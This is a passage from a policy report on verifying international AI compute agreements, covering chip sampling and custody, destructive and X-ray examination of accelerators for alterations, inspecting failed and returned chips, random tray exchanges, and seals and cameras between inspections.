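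The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* has useful rules for documenting and protecting samples. Within 24 hours of finishing an inspection, inspectors give the host a written list of the samples they are taking. The host countersigns to show that it has seen the list, but this doesn't imply agreement. Samples that inspectors carry are inviolable and exempt from customs duties. An AI agreement would need the same protection, plus an export-license exemption for accelerators on their way to a foreign laboratory.

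*Procedures for sample collection, handling, storage, transport, and analysis*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, includes a model custody form and calls for suitable packaging and temperatures. For a tray, that would mean antistatic wrapping, dry air and a padded crate.

A broken seal gives whichever side the result goes against a reason to reject it, even if nobody touched the chip. An operator with something to hide might want the seal to break. Inspectors should therefore be able to take another tray from the same site immediately, while the same freeze on moving hardware is in effect.

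### What can replace a split sample

Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), avoid many disputes by dividing samples. OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB* describes splitting a sample into portions where inspectors collect it. The host can keep some of each sample or take a duplicate. If the analysis can't be done on site, at least two designated laboratories have to do it. A host that disputes the result can test its own portion, which should have the same composition as the others.

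The IAEA also relies on duplicate samples. Its inspectors can obtain duplicates of the nuclear material samples that a plant takes for its own accounts. They also wipe surfaces with several cloths to pick up traces of uranium or plutonium. The agency's laboratory near Vienna gives the cloths code numbers and sends some to laboratories in member countries, whose analysts don't know where the cloths came from.

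Inspectors cannot divide a chip between laboratories, because each part of it does a different job. If the two dies in a Blackwell package went to different laboratories, the laboratory with one die could not find an alteration on the other. The examination also destroys the evidence, because nobody can look at a layer again once a laboratory has removed it.

A second chip is a good substitute for checking whether the factory built the chips as designed. Inspectors can take two chips from the same production batch and send them to different laboratories. A change in the factory's masks, the stencils that print the circuits, should appear in both.

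Paired chips work less well when inspectors suspect the owner. If the first chip is altered and the second is clean, the owner may have altered only the first. The clean chip is still useful for comparison, and the laboratory can keep it in dry storage for years, whereas some chemical samples degrade.

Two laboratories can't split a chip between them, so for a chip that only the owner could have altered, joint examination is probably the best substitute. Experts from both sides watch the work, and the laboratory removes each layer only after both sides have agreed in writing that the images of it are good enough. The images can be copied perfectly, so a second laboratory can repeat the analysis from the same raw data.

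Inspectors could also label chips with code numbers, as the IAEA does with its samples, and include one or two genuine chips so that analysts don't know which one is suspect. This is hard to combine with joint examination, because the operator's expert may recognise the operator's own chip. It also means destroying more chips.

### Taking the chip apart

Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, carried out one of the best public tests of whether this kind of examination can find altered circuits. An accelerator would need a similar procedure:

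1. The laboratory photographs and X-rays the package, heats the solder to free it from the board, and removes any metal lid.
2. A computer-controlled mill thins the silicon from the back. The back of an accelerator's dies normally faces the cold plate, so it is the easier side to reach.
3. A chemical, choline hydroxide in this experiment, dissolves the remaining silicon and exposes the lowest layer of the circuit from behind.
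4. A scanning electron microscope takes thousands of overlapping images, and software stitches them together.
5. The software aligns the result with the design file and compares the two, one standard cell at a time. Standard cells are small ready-made circuits, each performing a simple logical operation, that designers combine by the million.

This shows which cells are present and where they are, but not all the wiring that connects them. To check all of it, the laboratory has to polish or etch away the metal layers one by one and image each. A modern processor has more than 15 metal layers, according to *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022).

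Puschner and colleagues used four chips, each from a different manufacturing generation. They couldn't alter finished chips, so a "red team" made ten changes to each chip's design file. In each file, four changes made a working cell on the chip look like an unauthorised addition, and six made a cell look like a replacement for a different one. A "blue team" then looked for the differences without knowing where they were.

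| Generation | Cells | Area imaged | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

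The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) rounds the number of false alarms to 500. The comparison took only another two to five hours per chip. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. On the 28-nanometre chip, a speck or hair could hide a row of cells. A clean room and a microscope built for imaging chips should improve the results.

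Added cells were easier to find because they stood where the design had only filler, which contains no working circuit. Replaced cells were harder to find. Three of six were detected at 28 nanometres, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%, at 95% confidence. A malicious circuit would probably need several cells, which gives the laboratory more chances to detect it. If the laboratory had an independent 50% chance of spotting each of ten replaced cells, it would miss all ten about once in a thousand attempts. But two types of cell may look alike in every image, so the misses may not be independent and the laboratory could miss all ten more often than that.

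### Scaling up to an accelerator

A current accelerator is far larger and denser than any of these chips. Each of Blackwell's two dies is close to the largest size chipmaking equipment can print, so together they cover roughly 1,600 square millimetres. At the rate achieved on the 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would take nearly seven years to image a single layer.

Even that is optimistic, because Blackwell is made on a 4-nanometre-class process, several generations later. If its cells average ten transistors each, its 208 billion transistors make up about 21 billion cells. At the speed and false-alarm rate per cell achieved on the 28-nanometre chip, imaging them would take about 58 years and produce five million false alarms. But much of a GPU consists of regular blocks of memory, which are probably easier to check, and several microscopes can share the work. Some newer manufacturing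 processes put power wiring on the back of the silicon, and the laboratory would have to remove it before imaging the chip from that side.

Comparing two chips from the same batch would eliminate many false alarms, since dust rarely lands in the same place on both. If all the errors were independent, only about 1,250 of the five million would appear on both chips. But errors caused by the shape of a particular cell would still recur.

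Limiting the search to the circuits that implement the safeguard would save much more time. If those circuits covered five square millimetres, imaging one layer would take between eight days and about two months, depending on whether the time grows with the area or with the number of cells. The search might produce 16,000 false alarms, which an analyst could review in about 44 hours at ten seconds each. This search is practical, but it would miss an alteration elsewhere on the chip, such as one that bypasses the safeguard. Checking a few randomly chosen areas of the rest of the chip as well would make it riskier to hide an alteration there.

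### X-ray ptychography

X-rays can show the wiring in three dimensions, so examiners don't have to remove the layers one at a time. In ptychography, a narrow X-ray beam moves across the sample in small, overlapping steps. A detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays at each step, and software computes the structure that would produce all the patterns. The technique achieves its highest resolution at a synchrotron, a building-sized machine that produces very intense X-rays.

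Levi and Aeppli, working with colleagues at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, first imaged a cylinder ten micrometres wide from a 22-nanometre Intel processor. They then developed laminography, which tilts a flat chip so that the X-rays don't have to pass through its full width. Like Puschner and colleagues, they tested the method by changing a design file, and comparing the file with the image made the discrepancy obvious.

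The institute has since reached a resolution of 4 nanometres, a world record, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. The images showed individual transistors in a commercial 7-nanometre chip. But the sample was less than five micrometres wide, and Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that collecting the data took 40 hours. A synchrotron upgrade could in theory cut this to one hour.

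More recent methods are faster and more convenient. *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* (2025), from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, describes a different X-ray method that images part of a flat chip in minutes at a resolution of 50 nanometres. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) used a modified electron microscope with a better detector instead of a synchrotron. They imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over ten hours, compared with about 240 hours with their previous detector, and estimated that two hours would have been enough for a similar image.

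The last column of this table shows roughly how long one instrument would need to cover 1,600 square millimetres at the same pace:

| Method | Resolution | Sample | Time | Whole accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laminography, coarse | 500 nm | 0.3 mm square | 30 hours | 60 years |
| Laminography, fine | 19 nm | 40 µm wide | 60 hours | 8,700 years |
| Ptychography, 2024 | 4 nm | Under 5 µm wide | 40 hours | At least 370,000 years |
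| Argonne, 2025 | 50 nm | About 43 by 32 µm | Minutes | More than 2 years |
| Fonseca and colleagues, 2026 | 75–80 nm | About 1,200 µm³ | 10 hours | 5,000 years |

The Argonne estimate assumes one minute per scan and no time lost between scans. At 50 nanometres, its images would also blur the finest wires in a current accelerator. Other methods can resolve much finer detail than an inspector needs, but covering enough of the chip with them is difficult. Semiconductor Engineering's *3D Atomic-Scale Metrology of Strain Relaxation and Roughness in GAAFETs* (2026), for example, describes using electrons to examine prototype transistors at a resolution finer than the width of an atom.

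Levi and Aeppli expect brighter sources and better optics to raise the usable X-ray intensity by a factor of up to 10,000. They project that a scan of one square centimetre at 250 nanometres would then take less than 30 hours. At that rate, scanning both of an accelerator's dies would take about 20 days. A scan this coarse would miss changes to individual cells, but it might show larger changes to the upper wiring, which the laboratory could then examine more closely. The institute's instrument can scan an area up to 1.2 centimetres square, so each die would have to be cut into at least six pieces.

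An accelerator examined with these methods would be unlikely to work again, so its operator should expect to lose it. Researchers call the methods non-destructive because they leave the wiring in place, but the X-rays that Levi and Aeppli used penetrate only about 30 micrometres, so the laboratory would have to remove the package and thin the silicon. Fonseca and colleagues thinned their sample to six layers of circuitry and a few micrometres of silicon.

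### The reference design and the vendor's secrets

The laboratory depends on the vendor for the design files and has to know whether it received the right ones. Comparing a chip with a file shows only whether they differ, not which one was altered. In both experiments with planted changes, the file was altered. A dishonest vendor could supply a file that includes the chip's backdoor, so the two would match.

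One safeguard is for the vendor to keep the design files but give the inspecting body a hash of them before selling any chips, as with the site map. If the vendor corrects the design during production, it adds a hash of the new version. The hashes don't prove that the original design was trustworthy, so a country that distrusts the vendor would want its own experts to review the parts that implement the safeguard.

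The laboratory may not need the complete design, because the search for added and replaced cells relies mainly on each cell's position and type. The vendor could use meaningless codes for the types, since the software only has to check that cells with the same code look alike. The vendor would also have to mark which cells are filler.

The images are harder to protect because they are a partial copy of the design. In USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024), Levi predicts that laboratories could reverse-engineer chips, and even manufacture the copies, as a service. Images can also reveal how the factory makes its chips, which puts the manufacturer's secrets at risk as well as the vendor's.

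As with photographs taken on site, the images should stay on an offline computer, and the laboratory should report only the location and nature of any differences. For a joint examination, the laboratory could encrypt the raw images so that opening them requires one key from each side. The agreement should treat an operator's refusal to provide its key after a suspicious finding as a failure to cooperate, because it would block the second analysis. The vendor's representative could attend the examination but should not decide which images the laboratory takes.

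### Which laboratories both sides could trust

According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, a laboratory must be accredited and regularly pass proficiency tests to be designated. The accreditation is usually under ISO 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories. The proficiency tests cover handling samples, analysing them, maintaining the chain of custody and reporting the results. The director-general picks laboratories from the designated list for each case. The OPCW's scientific advisers believe that this network helps deter violations.

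No comparable network exists for AI chips, but the red team's method would make a cheap proficiency test because nobody would have to manufacture an altered chip. An examiner could alter a design file, send it to several laboratories along with genuine chips from the same batch, and count how many of the changes each laboratory finds and how many false alarms it raises. Puschner and colleagues have published their images, reduced design files and software, so laboratories could start practising on the older chip generations now.

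Finding neutral laboratories will be harder than testing them. Much of the expertise belongs to chipmakers, companies that analyse competitors' products, and government laboratories. Although the Paul Scherrer Institute is in Switzerland, China might object to it because its partners on the 4-nanometre work include the University of Southern California. The United States would presumably object to a Chinese laboratory receiving Nvidia's design files.

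Under an agreement between the two countries, each could nominate laboratories and reject a limited number of the other's. A laboratory in a third country could then examine a disputed chip with staff from both sides present. Domestic regulation can be simpler, with the regulator choosing any qualified laboratory that has no stake in the vendor, the operator or their competitors.

### The verdict, the bill and the remains

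The laboratory should report one of three results: no difference found in the areas examined, an unexplained difference, or an inconclusive examination. It should also state how much of the chip it examined, because finding no difference in five square millimetres of a 1,600-square-millimetre chip reveals little about the rest. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the final report to describe the laboratories' equipment and methods, and it lets the inspected country attach comments. A similar rule for chip inspections would let an operator or vendor explain a difference as a repair or a late design change.

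The convention gives inspectors ten days to write their report and allows 30 days for it to reach the director-general with the host's comments. Most chip examinations would take longer than ten days, so inspectors could report on the visit by that deadline and send the laboratory's findings later. Until the findings arrive, the operator should be able to keep using its other chips unless the on-site checks gave strong evidence of tampering.

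Somebody also has to pay for the lost chip. Patel and Nishball's estimate of $3.9 million for a rack is about $54,000 per accelerator. Removing a package would probably ruin its board, which holds two accelerators worth about $108,000. If the tray is out of service for a month, the operator also loses about $16,000 at a rental price of $5.45 per GPU-hour. A fair payment for one examined chip would therefore be around $124,000, or less if the hardware is old or the operator has a spare tray.

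The inspecting body should pay for a removed chip if the laboratory finds nothing wrong with it. If the operator tampered with the chip, the operator should bear the loss, and if the factory or vendor altered it, the vendor should pay. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a modest precedent, since the OPCW reimburses the inspected country for the inspectors' lodging, transport and working space. When accelerators are scarce, an operator may prefer a replacement board to money. If the number of chips is limited, the replacement should take the old board's place in the register so that it doesn't use up more of the operator's allowance.

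Laboratory time may cost as much as the hardware. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour for a microscope, imaging one layer of a five-square-millimetre area would cost between $19,000 and $160,000. Synchrotron time is also expensive, though Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution* describes its cost as comparable to that of other high-resolution methods, such as transmission electron microscopy.

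Destroying one accelerator from each of 230 trays would cost more than $12 million in hardware, even if the boards survived. Destructive examination makes more sense for one or two chips from each production batch and for any chip that on-site checks have flagged. Chips that operators are already returning to the vendor as faulty would be cheaper to destroy, though they can't replace a random sample.

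The laboratory should keep the fragments until the deadline for disputing its report has passed, then destroy them with both sides watching. Baker outlines a hypothetical verification system in which inspectors and cameras monitor the destruction of AI chips, because someone could report a chip as melted and divert it. The undamaged accelerators from an examined tray could also be diverted, so they should go back to the operator under seal. The operator needs a receipt for the accelerator that isn't returned, and its entry in the register should close on the day it is destroyed, so that nobody can reuse the serial number or blame the inspectors for other missing chips.

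## Inspecting chips during routine repair and return

A data center with 100,000 accelerators probably replaces several failed ones every day. Inspectors can have these chips examined in a laboratory without stopping any work, since they are already out of service. But the operator decides which chips to declare faulty and can keep any it has altered out of the repair process, so failed chips are a poor substitute for a random sample.

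### From fault to scrap

A fault often first appears as a numbered error code from NVIDIA's driver. Some faults clear when the operator restarts the job, but others require an engineer to reset the chip or reboot the server. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes these more serious faults on Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs. When part of a GPU's memory fails, the GPU switches to a spare row of memory. Delta's engineers replace GPUs that repeatedly fail to make this switch.

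To get a replacement from NVIDIA, a customer has to show that the chip is faulty. NVIDIA's *RMA Policy* (return merchandise authorization, the vendor's approval to return a product) relies on a test program called the field diagnostic. A chip qualifies if, for example, it has replaced 512 faulty memory rows. Blackwell GPUs can also switch to a spare memory channel, so some faults that would have qualified an older chip for return no longer do. If the diagnostic finds nothing wrong, NVIDIA's *RMA Process* (2023), written for an older generation, asks the customer to show that the fault recurs when the board is moved to another machine.

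A support engineer then has to confirm that the return is necessary. When NVIDIA sends the replacement first, the customer must ship the faulty equipment back within ten days of receiving the replacement. A support package from NVIDIA (2025) includes troubleshooting for GB300 hardware but returns only for networking products, so a faulty tray from a rack-scale system probably goes to the company that built the server rather than to NVIDIA.

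An inspector could examine the hardware at several points along the way:

| Stage | What happens | What an inspector could do |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The operator tests a chip that it has taken out of the job | Read the fault log and authenticate the chip, if it still responds |
| Tray swap | Technicians install a spare and carry the old tray away | Authenticate the other three chips beforehand, then photograph the boards |
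| Repair depot | Staff replace a board or a part | Compare the board before and after the repair |
| Return to the vendor | Engineers look for the cause of the fault | X-ray the package or have a laboratory open it |
| Refurbishment | A repaired chip goes back into stock | Record its condition before anyone installs it |
| Scrap | The owner gives the chip up | Take it for destructive examination |

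Routine repairs usually leave enough time to inspect a chip. Arfeen and colleagues assume that replacing failed hardware takes three to five days, and think even this may underestimate the wait for hardware in high demand. A few hours of photographs and X-rays would add little to that.

The fault limits what inspectors can check. Inspectors can't authenticate a dead chip, so they may have to rely on its label. Electrical measurements are also hard to interpret, because a broken component can change them as much as an added one. Photographs, X-rays and laboratory work are still useful for most failed chips. The other three chips in the tray will usually still work, so inspectors can run every check on them.

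### How many chips fail

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faulty GPU memory among 16,384 GPUs in 54 days. The total of 220 is equivalent to about 9 a year for every 100 chips. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) quotes percentages for the same two causes, 30.1% and 17.2% of 419 interruptions, which give a total of about 198, or 8 a year for every 100 chips. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

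One newer figure is lower and another is higher. In the job on about 32,000 GPUs that Salpekar and colleagues describe, faulty memory caused 155 of 678 interruptions and faulty GPU computation caused 50. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, with eight GPUs in each server, so these two causes account for about 3 interruptions a year for every 100 chips. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 of the newer B200 GPUs, where driver error codes identified ten GPU failures in 55 days.

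| Hardware | What the source counts | Per 100 chips per year | At 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 16,384 GPUs (Llama 3) | Interruptions from GPUs and their memory | 8–9 | 8,200–9,100 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | The same | 3 | 3,200 |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | GPU failures with an error code | 13 | 13,000 |

Ten failures are too few to estimate Lablup's rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to 24. Arfeen and colleagues expect 72-GPU racks to fail more often than Meta's eight-GPU servers because the racks contain more parts.

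None of these figures is a count of replaced chips. For each of the ten failures in Lablup's cluster, NVIDIA's recommended first response was to restart the software, reset the GPU or reboot the server. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two studies of how often a restart is enough. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and restarting the training processes could resolve 73% of failures in a study of 256 GPUs. One bad chip can also interrupt a job many times before anyone finds it, and operators replace some slow chips that never stopped a job.

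GPU replacements seem to rise and fall with failures. Kokolis and colleagues compared two Meta research clusters. Technicians replaced GPUs about three times as often in the cluster that had 2.8 times as many failures per server.

Applying the two restart rates to the two Meta figures gives a range of 900 to 7,000 chips replaced a year at a site with 100,000 chips. Two of the four combinations come to about 2,450, so 2,500 a year, or seven a day, is a reasonable working figure. It is rough because the restart rates cover all kinds of failures, not just GPU failures. If technicians remove a whole tray for each faulty chip, inspectors could examine up to 10,000 chips a year.

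Other evidence suggests a higher rate, at least for ageing chips. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a study of the 18,688 GPUs in the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019. The GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, which *GATE* converts to about 30 failures a year for every 100 chips. *ReviveMoE* cites IBM for hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. If those rates are for eight-GPU servers and each failure involves one faulty GPU, they equal 3 to 7.5 failures a year for every 100 chips.

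NVIDIA's warranty claim payments also rose, from $81 million in 2024 to $894 million in 2025, according to Warranty Week's *Discrete GPU Warranty Expenses* (2026). Claims grew from 0.17% of product sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.90% in the fourth. These percentages don't show what share of data-center chips were returned, because they are based on revenue and include gaming cards, and because repairs became more expensive over the same period.

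### Why failed chips are not a random sample

Even the low estimate of 900 chips a year is well above the 230 that a random sample requires. At a site where 1% of chips were altered, 2,500 failed chips would include about 25 altered ones, if altered chips failed as often as others and the operator returned every one that failed. Inspectors who recognized every altered chip would be almost certain to catch the operator.

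An operator that knows returned chips are inspected won't return an altered chip as is. It can repair the chip itself, undo the alteration before sending it in, or leave it unrepaired. It loses little by not returning an altered chip, because the vendor might refuse to replace it anyway. NVIDIA's warranty for a small desktop computer excludes damage from tampering and from repairs by anyone NVIDIA hasn't authorized, and its data-center terms are probably similar.

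Operators already set aside machines they suspect have problems without sending them for repair. Lablup's cluster had 63 servers and trained on 60 at a time. Three servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from the main job. Operators kept some servers out of the main job by giving them a small job of their own, often because they seemed slow. This practice is legitimate, but an inspector would find it hard to tell such a server from one the operator was hiding.

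Hiding altered chips takes discipline. With 2,500 failed chips a year, an operator would have to hold back about 91% of its altered failures to bring the inspectors' chance of finding one below 90%. Technicians and contractors who don't know which chips are altered could easily send a few back by mistake, and telling them which chips to hold back would create more potential whistleblowers. Inspecting failed chips may therefore catch careless operators, but a clean result is only weak evidence that an operator has no altered chips, because a careful one could have held them back.

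The bias matters less when inspectors are checking whether the factory built the chips as designed, because the operator can't send in a clean chip from a batch where every chip is flawed. Taking failed chips apart also costs the operator almost nothing.

### Accounting for every failed chip

A full record of failed chips would make it harder for the operator to hold any back. The operator would log each fault, removal and destination by serial number, and inspectors would compare the entries with receipts from the repair depot and the vendor. Part of the record can come from the chip itself, because an NVIDIA GPU sets a flag when it runs out of ways to repair its memory. This flag can be read through the server's own software or through a separate management channel. Inspectors should ask about any chip that has the flag set but no record of being returned.

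Inspectors would have to track individual chips, because the total number returned is almost no help in detecting withheld ones. An operator that withheld all 25 of its altered chips that failed would return 2,475 chips instead of 2,500, but chance alone would typically move the total by about 50. Real failure rates vary even more. In one cluster that Kokolis and colleagues studied, the rate rose from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days within a year.

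Accounting also has to cover chips that leave for repair just before an inspection. Inspectors should be able to examine these chips at the depot, and the operator should not be able to close a chip's entry in the register by calling the chip faulty. But even full accounting can't reveal an altered chip that never fails, or one that the operator repairs without recording the fault.

### Exchanging randomly drawn trays for spares

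The better remedy is for inspectors, rather than the operator, to choose the trays. They select trays at random, and repair crews swap them for spares during their ordinary rounds. After inspection, the removed trays become spares themselves. Inspecting 230 trays a year would add about 9% to the number of swaps at a site that already makes 2,500.

Waiting for a repair in the same rack would take too long. At 2.5 replacements a year for every 100 chips, a 72-chip rack needs one about every 200 days, which gives an operator plenty of time to restore a tray it knows inspectors want. The exchange should instead happen the next time a crew is working anywhere in the hall, which would usually be the same day. If the tray belongs to a large training job, the crew can wait for the job's next restart.

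Inspectors could draw four or five trays a week and reveal each serial number only when the crew is ready to pull the tray. The firmware freeze and identity checks would be the same as in a larger inspection. If each examination took five days, three or four trays would be away at any time, far fewer than the 500 spares Lenovo recommends for a site this size.

Weekly exchanges would detect altered chips more slowly than a single large inspection. If 1% of trays hold altered chips, a weekly draw of this size takes about 16 weeks to reach a 50% chance of finding one and a year to reach 90%, while a single large inspection could reach 90% within days. Weekly exchanges would therefore suit rules that an operator would have to break for months, and inspectors would still need the right to take a full sample at once when they have reason to suspect a violation.

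### Checking replacements and retired chips

Every repair also brings in hardware that inspectors haven't seen. NVIDIA reserves the right to supply refurbished replacements for workstation graphics cards, and replacement data-center boards may also be refurbished. A refurbished board can have marks from legitimate repairs that a later inspector would mistake for tampering.

Replacement trays are easy to check because they arrive boxed at a loading dock, before any job depends on them. One X-ray machine could image seven trays in seven hours, at 30 minutes for each of a tray's two boards. Inspectors could record the serial numbers at the same time, then authenticate the chips and take a timing fingerprint during the operator's own tests. At the next inspection, they could compare each tray with its own earlier images instead of a reference from a different batch. But someone could still alter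 a tray after it passes this first inspection.

Once chips are retired, the operator can no longer keep them out of the repair process by saying that they work. A site that replaces its 100,000 chips every five years retires an average of 20,000 a year. A rule could forbid the operator from selling, moving or scrapping any of them until inspectors have had a chance to draw a sample, and could count any chip the operator couldn't produce as a failure. Retired chips are also the cheapest working chips to destroy in a laboratory, although some will still have resale value.

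A final inspection comes years late and can detect only some alterations. An operator can reload genuine firmware before handing a chip over, but it may be unable to remove every trace of work on the board or inside the package. The prospect of inspection could deter an operator that expects to face the same regulator in five years, but it would do much less to deter a government that expects to have left the agreement by then.

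### Repair as an opportunity for tampering

Repair also gives an operator an innocent reason to open trays, heat solder and bring in parts. Fresh solder on an altered board looks suspicious at a site that never repairs boards, but not at one that often does. Inspectors need photographs from before and after each repair, a list of the parts used, and a rule about who may do the work. The simplest rule would allow the site's technicians to swap whole trays but leave all work on boards to depots that inspectors can visit.

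Independent workshops in China show how common the necessary skills have become. The United States banned exports of NVIDIA's A100 and H100 chips to China in 2022, and in 2025 NVIDIA couldn't legally repair them there. About a dozen small companies repaired them instead, according to the Reuters report *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). One fixes up to 500 NVIDIA AI chips a month and has a test room with space for 256 servers. Another says it can repair up to 200 a month. Buying, selling and repairing these chips is legal in China.

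The workshops test software, replace fans and broken parts, and repair circuit boards and memory faults. Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* adds that they can probably replace capacitors and resistors and resolder whole GPU packages, though nobody can repair a cracked die. One firm charges $1,400 to $2,800 per chip, and the other charges about 10% of the original price.

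There is no report of these workshops altering a safeguard, but their prices help in estimating what tampering would cost. Ansari considered it economically implausible to edit the circuits of thousands of chips one at a time, and that still seems right for changes inside the silicon. Work on the board is much cheaper. If an alteration took about as much labour as a repair, altering 1,000 chips would cost $1.4 million to $2.8 million and occupy the larger workshop for two months. The accelerators would be worth about $54 million at the GB200 prices used earlier. Labour costs would therefore do little to protect a safeguard that someone could defeat by replacing a part on the board.

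These figures come mainly from A100 and H100 chips, whose boards are probably easier to reach than those in a liquid-cooled GB300 tray. The volume of repairs suggests that many owners find it practical to use restricted products without approved support, although an NVIDIA spokesperson quoted by BNN Bloomberg called this a nonstarter, both technically and economically.

Smuggled chips never go through NVIDIA's returns, so inspecting returns would reveal nothing about them, but inspecting the repair workshops might. Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. At that rate, two workshops together repairing 700 chips a month would serve a stock of roughly 17,000 to 42,000 chips. This is a rough upper range because 700 is the most they can handle. Repair records and purchases of spare parts could therefore lead inspectors to unregistered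 chips.

### Shredded parts and export rules on servicing

An operator may prefer to shred a failed part rather than let it leave with a customer's data on it. In the forum thread *Questions*, NVIDIA told a customer that it wipes a returned machine's drive after receiving it, so the customer has to trust both NVIDIA and the carrier. A cloud company with tenants who handle sensitive data may not accept that.

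That is a good reason to shred drives, but not accelerators, which lose the data in their working memory soon after the power goes off. Inspectors could let the operator destroy the drives immediately but require it to keep the boards until inspectors have examined them or declined to. If the operator insists on shredding a board, inspectors should see it first and watch the destruction, because shredding would otherwise be the easiest way to get rid of an altered chip. Shredding can be expensive, since an operator that has received a replacement in advance normally has to send the broken unit back.

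Export rules can also keep chips from reaching the vendor. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in guidance that exporting advanced chips to a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent requires a license, wherever the company is located, according to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The guidance doesn't require genuine data center operators that otherwise follow the rules to stop servicing or disposing of the chips they have. It applies only until further notice and predates the November 2026 changes, so an operator would want to check that it still holds.

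Permission to service a chip may not include permission to import a replacement. A company that can't get a license for a replacement has a strong reason to have the chip repaired locally, where inspectors would need the host government's consent to examine it. When a chip goes back to the United States, American officials could examine it without asking a foreign government, and BIS could make that examination a condition of the license for the replacement.

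## Seals, cameras and resident inspectors between visits

If inspectors have examined a tray and can show that nobody has opened it since, they don't need to examine it again. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge and relies on seals and cameras to maintain it between visits. At a site with 100,000 accelerators, perfectly reliable seals could cut the number of trays that inspectors open each year from 230 to about 22. But data center staff open trays every day for repairs, and a seal can't reveal a firmware change that arrives over the network.

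### Seals

A tamper-evident seal is a closure that nobody can open and restore without leaving a trace. The best place for one is probably the tray's cover. Technicians could then slide the tray out and back without breaking the seal, but would have to break it to reach the boards. The seal would have to be visible from the front of the rack so that inspectors could check it without pulling the tray. Vendors might have to add a suitable place for it.

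Inspectors can seal all 25,000 trays at the site without first opening each one. They can freeze hardware changes, seal every tray, and then draw the usual sample of 230. If the sample is clean, the seals preserve that result but don't make it more certain, because an altered tray that the sample missed will stay altered under an intact seal.

One seal per tray would be a large program by nuclear standards. The IAEA verified 26,000 seals in 2023, about as many as this one site would need. Inspectors must return the agency's older metal seals to headquarters for checking. A newer type that inspectors can verify on the spot is gradually replacing them, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). A new electronic seal was also in use at eight facilities in four countries by mid-2025. Electronic seals typically monitor a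 loop of optical fibre and record when someone opens it.

Seals cost the operator little. At an illustrative $20 each, 25,000 seals would cost $500,000, about the price of nine accelerators. The seals also reveal little about the operator's business beyond how often it repairs trays.

A skilled person may be able to open a seal without leaving a visible trace, or replace it with a copy. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested many commercial seals and defeated most of them within minutes, using ordinary tools. Cankaya points out that an attacker can practise in secret on replicas of the monitoring equipment. An operator that has learned to defeat one seal can probably defeat them all, so checking more seals won't help, and inspectors still need to open some trays.

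### Cameras

A camera aimed at the racks shows who pulled which tray and when. The IAEA maintained 1,376 cameras at nuclear facilities in 2023. If one camera could cover the fronts of ten racks, the site's roughly 1,400 racks would need about 140 cameras.

Watching the recordings takes more work than installing the cameras. The IAEA has authorized deep-learning software to review images at seven facilities in Canada, which substantially reduces inspectors' review time. A data hall is busier than most nuclear storage areas, so the software would have to ignore people walking past and flag only trays that move. If it ran on a computer at the site, inspectors could see only the flagged clips. Unfiltered recordings would reveal much more, such as new equipment, cable routes and staff routines.

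Cameras can't see inside a closed tray, and they sometimes fail. The agency reports that its cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems were available more than 99.9% of the time, measured by failures per use. It also approved a dual system of containment and surveillance for a store in Brazil, which provides a backup if one part fails. Seals could likewise back up cameras. If a camera covering ten racks failed for an hour, inspectors could check the seals on those racks' 180 trays instead of opening the trays.

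The IAEA also uses laser curtains, which detect anyone who enters a storage area, so inspectors don't have to seal each container of nuclear fuel separately. By the end of 2024 it had installed such systems at five facilities. A laser curtain could protect a locked room holding 500 spare trays, but technicians would constantly set it off in a working aisle.

None of this equipment helps if a government ends access. In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) reported that its inspectors had been unable for almost a year to visit the Iranian nuclear facilities affected by the military attacks of June 2025. The agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the material there, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. After a similar gap at a data center, inspectors would have to start again with a full sample.

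### Control of the doors

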